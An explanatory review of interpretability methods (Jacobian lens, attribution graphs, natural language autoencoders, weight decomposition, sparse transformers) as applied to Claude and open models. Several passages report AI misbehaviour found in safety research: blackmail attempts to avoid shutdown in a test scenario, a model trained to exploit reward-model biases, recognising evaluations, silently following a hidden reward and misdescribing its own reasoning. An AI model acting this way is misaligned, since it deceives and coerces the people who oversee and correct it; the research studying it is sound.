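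If many processes can read the same representation, one swap should change the answers to many questions. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They tested countries, months, animals and numbers, with four questions per category and twelve swaps per question. The model gave the answer that matched the swapped-in concept in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

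Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, accounting for 42 of the 76 successes overall. Swaps between numbers never succeeded at normal strength. Swaps generally failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model either handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for number words. The claim that many processes share a representation is therefore well supported for countries but much weaker in general.

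### Tasks that ignore the swap

Some tasks use the same information but do not respond to a swap. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the activations at the question that came with it. In a second experiment, the model read text with lines of limited length, and the researchers replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties:

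| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |
| State the length of the line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | F | S |
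| Continue the text and break the line | Correct width | Same width |

The pattern held across eight passages for the language tasks and eleven for the line-length tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the language tasks, including those the swap did not affect. Numbers, by contrast, were almost absent from the lens when the model only had to continue the text, but appeared when it had to state the line length or use it in a further step.

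Gurnee and colleagues call tasks such as naming an author flexible, because the question determines what the model has to do with the information. They call continuing a text automatic. In the language experiment, the swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model could still get the language from the passage, which was full of Spanish words. The line-length experiment is more convincing because its swap covered every position.

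### Removing the strongest concepts

A broader test removed the contents of the J-space instead of exchanging one concept. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, since removing those could have prevented it from stating an answer it had already found. In the strongest of three versions of the test, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

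They then tested Sonnet 4.5 with the vectors removed on fourteen kinds of task. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, judging whether a review was positive, recognising ungrammatical sentences and finding an answer in a given text. It did much worse at analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, translating and writing sonnets, and fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on all of these. On school mathematics problems, removing the vectors did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This suggests that written steps can hold some of what the J-space otherwise has to.

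Removing a few concepts can also show how they influence behaviour. In one safety test, the model discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13, and the share of runs in which its reasoning described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%. It still refused in most runs, so recognising the test only partly explains its good behaviour.

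### Whether "automatic" means fixed

Training might have built a dedicated circuit that takes the length of a line and produces a line break, without putting the length into a form the model can output in words. In that case, automatic tasks would depend on fixed computation. But the model might equally be using flexible computation along directions that the J-lens does not detect. The swaps and removals would leave the task intact in both cases.

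The line-length experiment offers some support for a separate route. The same lens showed the numbers when the question required them, so it can detect line lengths in at least one form. A further experiment with Sonnet 4.5 also suggests a separate route. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, "Python" rose in the lens, but a probe for Python with its J-space part removed hardly responded. That probe responded strongly to real Python code. So the model has a representation of the programming language that barely changes when it is told to imagine a different one.

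Other results suggest that the J-lens misses some of the information that activations encode. *MicroLens* (2026) applied it to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on prompts that ask for the opposite of a word. Only one of 100 swaps worked. At the word "comfortable", the lens showed formatting tokens, although the activation encoded the word. Swaps moved the activation in the right direction only when the lens could show the original word at its own position. Someone relying on the lens alone might have concluded that finding opposites is automatic in this model.

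In its everyday sense, the word "automatic" also fits the results poorly. Gurnee and colleagues say that it could instead be defined as not depending on the J-space, but then the finding that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would be true by definition. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space, but scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell well below those of Haiku 4.5 when the researchers removed the strongest concepts. The removal seems to impair recognising the right fact among four options less than producing it.

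Showing that a task relies on fixed computation would require finding the components that carry it out and checking that they stay the same across inputs and training checkpoints. Gurnee and colleagues did not do this for line breaks, and they say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of self-contained modules. They established only that some tasks do not depend on the J-lens vectors they changed, and other components may be able to take over when researchers remove one route.

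### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues divide Sonnet 4.5's layers into three bands. Up to about layer 38, the lens shows mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, which they call the workspace, it shows concepts that often persist for several tokens. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the next token. They admit that they chose the later boundary from the data, without a principled definition of the difference between a concept and a planned output.

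Because the lens itself supplied most of this evidence, they also tested the first boundary without it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

Here e_A and e_B are the vectors for the two countries, and α runs from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with α, so a mixture of 60% France and 40% China stayed roughly in between. From about layer 38, the activation was usually close to that of one country or the other, and it switched abruptly at some value of α. The model's interpretation of the word therefore settles within a forward pass, at about the depth where the J-lens output becomes readable. Such mixtures never occur in ordinary text, so the interpretation may settle earlier for normal inputs.

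The direction that represents a concept changes across layers. The logit lens uses the same direction for a word in every layer, so it can serve as a fixed reference. At around layer 38, the J-lens vectors were almost perpendicular to the logit lens directions. Over the next 20 layers, the average cosine between them rose to about 0.7, and it approached 1 near the output. A detector for "spider" built at layer 40 would therefore probably work poorly at layer 80.

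A model can use the same concept differently at different depths. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it. Removing the "France" vector in later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France". Removing it in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it fail about five times as often when instructed to name a different one. The early representation seems to help the model avoid the word.

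The contents of the J-space also change quickly from token to token. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any point, counting all the workspace layers. When the model read a list of animals, most of them were in the J-space almost from the start, including some the model had not read yet. If the list then changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

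The lack of readable J-lens output in the early layers could still be a fault of the lens. In *MicroLens*, adding a word's logit-lens direction at layers 7 to 9 of Gemma produced the intended output every time, while adding its J-lens direction worked at most 7% of the time. Early activations may mostly encode the input word, which would favour the logit lens. In Claude, however, Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens swaps worked more often than logit-lens swaps on two-step questions.

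The lens may also fail for mathematical reasons. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians averaged. For example, the average of a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right is the zero matrix, which maps every vector to zero. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a self-described work in progress, attributes the lens's early failure partly to its linear approximation of nonlinear layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant, the R-lens, that can bring out different directions, especially in early layers.

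### What post-training changed

The checkpoint studies did not cover post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues also compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after this stage. The J-space already existed in the base model, so training to predict text is enough to produce it. They do not know when it first appears during pretraining or whether it appears suddenly.

Post-training changed which concepts the lens showed and how early they appeared. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still reading this sentence, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". For the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels". When the dose was normal, the lens showed "safe" for the post-trained model. Both models responded with sympathy to nine messages that mentioned a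 death in passing, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" were more prominent in the post-trained model while it read the user's text.

The post-trained model also seemed to detect its own mistakes. When the researchers told it not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept nearly always appeared in the lens. Words beginning with "fail" then appeared in 93% of trials, compared with 17% in the base model. They never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation tentative because the words could be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure.

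The researchers also tried to change the J-space on purpose. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which discussed principles such as honesty. Although the model was not asked to reflect during the evaluation, its dishonesty score on a test about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more common in the J-space. Removing the vectors for 176 such words brought the score back to 0.22, but had no effect on the original model.

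On a second test, about hidden deceptive instructions, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and the removal raised it only to 0.23. The removal also made the original model worse on this test, so this result is weaker evidence that those words caused the improvement. As with stepwise internalisation, training on written text changed what the model computes without writing it out, although here the evaluation never asked for that text.

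### Concepts without a single token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only show longer words in pieces. It showed "black" in the blackmail test and "phot" for "photosynthesis". It also produces a plain list, so if "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the list does not show how the model relates them. At some positions, the top words make no sense.

Gurnee and colleagues partly solved the first problem with a second method, which averages the activations at points where a chosen word is likely to come next. It let them swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the composer of Swan Lake, which changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". But like the tuned lens, the method sometimes shows the final answer before the model has computed the steps towards it.

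### Outside commentary and replication

Anthropic studied its own models, and outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude without access to its weights. The company published its code and prompts and invited comments from outside experts. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the result a landmark in consciousness research. Dehaene and Naccache are experts on the comparison, but they are not neutral about the theory that Anthropic's paper builds on, because they helped develop it.

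Dehaene and Naccache's main reservation was that the first draft did not show an abrupt, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then added the experiment with mixed countries. Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing whether the model can connect two things across a gap. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last. Preliminary results suggest that removing J-space contents harms prediction of the last word when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent.

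Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, in the same collection, consider the study the strongest evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research. They remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences, and they have doubts about parts of the case for a workspace. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, concludes that the study does not show whether the models have subjective experience.

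Independent tests on open models support parts of the account. According to the introduction to the commentaries, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model. *MicroLens* found that J-lens swaps in the Gemma model changed the answer for 73% of pairs on one factual task and 45% on another, so the method can work in a much smaller model, although it failed on opposites. *JLence*, a separate implementation for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, found that its Jacobians matched the effects of small direct changes to the activations to within about 2%, which confirms the calculation but not the claims about a workspace.

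*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used the lens on 25 prompts where Minerva-7B gave a false answer although other evidence suggested that it had the right one. Removing the false answer's J-lens direction worked better on 11 prompts than removing a random direction of the same size, and worse on none. Removing the random direction changed seven of the outputs but corrected none, so disturbance alone does not explain the improvement.

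## Other tools for exposing hidden structure, and how they are checked

The Jacobian lens showed 21 and then 42 inside Claude Opus 4.5, but not how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. To find that out, researchers have to trace how representations influence one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to do this. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others while a model produced a single token.

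### Building an attribution graph

The method replaces a model's MLPs, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things, with features that are easier to interpret. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding an activation. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

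a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers:

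1. run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the error in each predicted MLP output;
2. build a copy in which features replace the MLPs, hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values, and add the errors back in, so that the copy gives exactly the same output;
3. calculate how much each feature s contributes to each later feature t, which is a_s · w_{s→t}, where w_{s→t} is the combined strength of the direct paths between them;
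4. remove the features with the least influence on the output, which typically cuts their number to a tenth and the share of behaviour explained by 20%;
5. label the remaining features, group similar ones, and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Its attribution graph contains several parallel paths. On one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which then activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and one of their features stands for sums near 92. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95.

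The feature for the pair is necessary because a feature can only add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose a single feature detected a sum of 5 in one step by responding to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its combined input for those two problems equals its combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same digits occur in the same places. It would therefore also respond to at least one of the wrong pairs. A model can avoid this by first detecting individual pairs and then grouping those with the same result.

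Claude therefore seems to have stored small facts, such as that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and to combine them with estimates. It neither recalls the whole answer nor follows the method taught in school. This resembles the "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, although Claude's heuristics build on one another. Almost none of the features represented the complete sum until the last few layers.

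To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of selected features in the original model. When they did this to the features for a final 6, the last-digit path collapsed but the estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 when working out the last digit. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The test supports the separation into two paths, but the graph does not predict every detail.

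If someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. So a model can describe its method wrongly even when its answer is right.

Written reasoning can be wrong in the same way. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features in Claude for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. The square root finding is stronger, because the method captures only part of what happens inside the model and could have missed a cosine calculation.

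### What the graph leaves out

Without the added errors, the features reproduce the model much less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller research model with 18 layers, using prompts that it completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement chose the same next token as the model only half the time. The error in the reconstructed MLP outputs averaged about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a deliberately garbled request for malware, almost everything in the graph at the request's tokens was reconstruction error, so the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.

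Adding the errors back guarantees the same output but not the same mechanism. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the copy, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the mismatch grew with each further layer. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation in the original model. The graphs are therefore a good guide to which features matter, but not to the exact effect of a change many layers later. The tests on individual prompts were also lenient, because the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

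The graph can also misrepresent the layer at which something happens. In the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each covered a single layer showed a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. This simplifies the graph, but a researcher trying to find the layer where the representation settled would get a different answer from each version.

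The largest gap is that the graphs do not explain why the model attends to particular words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the name came from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended to it. The explanation is probably an induction head, which attends to whatever followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

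Later graphs include some of this information. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one to study a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own answer instead of a tool's. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question. When it wrote its answer, the model attended to both this early result and the tool's output, but more strongly to the early result. It had done the calculation without writing it down, then used the result many tokens later.

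Outside researchers can build similar graphs for open models with *circuit-tracer*, a software library that works with existing transcoders. The library can also change the transcoders' features to test a graph. Reading a graph takes more work than computing it. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

### Turning an activation into text

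Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the graph of the rigged tool to check a different method, the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. The autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation h in place of a word and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces an activation ĥ. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the distance between h and ĥ, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for explanations that do the same.

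The researchers measured success as the share of variance explained:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their explanations missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

Text can score well on this measure without being readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This training alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In early experiments without it, some runs drifted into garbled text even as their scores rose. To check whether the finished explanations contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful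 information was in the ordinary meaning.

In the case of the rigged tool, the explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool. Alone, they would be weak evidence, because the verbaliser is also a language model and might have done the arithmetic itself, as a powerful probe could, if the activation encoded only the numbers in the question. The attribution graph supports the same conclusion without involving the verbaliser, which makes this much less likely.

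### Why accurate reconstructions can come with false sentences

The score applies to the whole explanation, so a false sentence does not lower it if the reconstructor ignores that sentence. A false sentence may even raise the score. In one test, the text was about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The name still indicates the right country, period and subject, which could bring the reconstructed activation closer to the original.

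Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the claims in many explanations with the original text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Deleting a true claim generally damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to use for judging individual sentences. Repetition was a better sign, since claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same.

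These checks work only for claims about the text, which anyone can look up. To test claims about what the model is computing, the researchers edited the explanations. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt described a reward for even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanations at one token, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting activations to the model. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. Since the edit did not mention any odd number, it probably changed how the model represented the reward.

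However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface. In a test with a rhyming couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation produced the intended rhyme only about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6. The explanations evidently contain some information that the model uses, but the rebuilt activation is not a reliable substitute for the real one.

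### Audits with natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. This version had learned to exploit the supposed biases of the models that score answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to find the common cause of dozens of such habits. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder but no access to the training data, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

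The result also depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced explanations that mentioned the biased scoring models, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had some knowledge of these biases in its own weights. That knowledge is useful in an audit, but it means an explanation can mention a bias that the activation does not encode.

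The method also provided evidence that Claude recognises tests without writing that it does. Anthropic found signs of this on 26% of problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. To check the measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although some changes were within the noise. They warn against reading the percentages as the model's actual degree of suspicion. In a test about blackmail, the autoencoder detected suspicion less often than Claude expressed it in writing, partly because the researchers examined only 50 tokens of each long response.

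The method's use is limited by the compute it needs. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each activation takes hundreds of tokens to explain, so analysing every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

The explanations also describe a single activation, not the algorithm that produced it. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes giving the verbaliser the difference between the input and the output of several layers, so that it would describe what those layers did.

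### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Some researchers try to divide a model's weights, instead of its activations, into meaningful parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed that the parts should add up to the original weights, each part should be simple, and the model should need as few parts as possible for any one input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the whole of a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

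They write each weight matrix as a sum,

W ≈ u_1v_1ᵀ + u_2v_2ᵀ + u_3v_3ᵀ + …

Given an input x, part c contributes u_c(v_c · x). It reads the input along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. If x has no component along v_c, the part contributes nothing and can be removed without effect. The sum can have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate overlapping computations.

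A second network estimates how important each part is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down, but also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when unimportant parts are weakened or removed in any combination. The combinations matter because parts can cancel out. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would class both as unimportant. Removing just one shifts the logit by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use an optimiser to search for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and train to reduce that change.

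The result had about 10,000 active parts, and the model used an average of 205 of them per token. Some of them explain attention, which the early attribution graphs could not. In one layer, a part of the matrix that determines what kind of token to attend to was active on certain linking verbs, such as "is". Together with a part of the matrix that determines which tokens are of that kind, it formed a detector for "it" followed by such a verb. Parts like these usually spanned several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only a piece of each. As a further check, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand some of the weights involved in predicting emotions, and the model's predictions changed as intended.

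Using only the parts classed as important raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, roughly the difference between choosing among 15 equally likely tokens and choosing among 19. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

The decomposition's main weakness appears when the search for harmful removals runs longer. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.8, but after 160 steps it was 25. Assigning the same probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8. Some supposedly unimportant parts therefore still matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they agree that the decomposition does not withstand the longer search.

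### Training models with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a model that is easy to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, which leaves each unit with few connections to trace. On simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar loss, so the small size does not just reflect a worse model.

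They also tested whether the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for their tasks. A circuit could perform its task without the rest of the network, and removing only the circuit severely damaged performance. Many circuit studies test only sufficiency, but a sufficient circuit could still be one of several that do the same job.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to interpret individual weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models such as the 70-million-weight Pythia. However, it describes these transformers as retaining only "some language modeling capability", so the gain in interpretability comes with weaker language modeling.

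The more basic problem is that a sparse model is a different model, so even if it multiplies by a readable method, an ordinary model may multiply in another way. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. Training requires networks that combine layers from both models to predict text well. This links the two models' representations, but it does not guarantee that both models compute a result in the same way.

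### Comparing the tools

The table compares these methods with the others researchers use to study learned representations and unwritten steps. "Presence" means a tool can detect information in the activations, and "use" means it can show whether the output depends on something.

| Tool | What it takes in | What it returns | Presence or use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations with known labels | A predicted property | Presence | May work out the property itself |
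| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A short list of active features | Presence | Splits or misses concepts |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several checkpoints | Shared features and their strength at each checkpoint | Presence | May split one lasting feature into several |
| Logit lens | One activation | Ranked tokens | Presence | Misreads many early and middle layers |
| Tuned lens | One activation | Ranked tokens | Presence | May show an answer before the model computes it |
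| Jacobian lens | One activation | Ranked tokens | Presence, and use after a swap | Misses concepts that don't match a single token |
| Patchscopes | One activation and a new prompt | A description in words | Presence | May produce common names the activation does not encode |
| Activation patching | Activations from two runs | A change in output | Use | May create a route the model did not use |
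| Ablation | A component or direction to remove | A loss of ability | Use | Misses components that have substitutes |
| Attribution graph | One prompt | A map of influences between features | Use, after interventions | Leaves reconstruction errors and much of attention unexplained |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | An explanation in sentences | Presence, and use after an edit | Includes false details |
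| Weight decomposition | Weights and sample text | Simple parts and their importance at each token | Use | Fails when a long search picks the removals |
| Weight-sparse training | Training text | A new model with small circuits | Use, in the new model | Ordinary models may work differently |
| Restricted and excluded loss | A network whose algorithm is known | The progress of that algorithm during training | Use | Requires a full analysis of the finished network |
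| Local learning coefficient | Weights and training data | How freely the weights can vary | Neither | Does not identify the algorithm |
| Branched training runs | Copies of a partly trained network | The error between their final weights | Neither | Covers only the disturbance tested |
| Forced answering | Reasoning cut short | An early answer | Presence | Later reasoning might have changed the answer |
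| Time horizon without written reasoning | Questions with human solving times | The task length solved half the time | Neither | Cannot separate memory from computation |
| Opaque serial depth | A model's architecture | An upper limit on unwritten sequential steps | Neither | The model may use far fewer steps |
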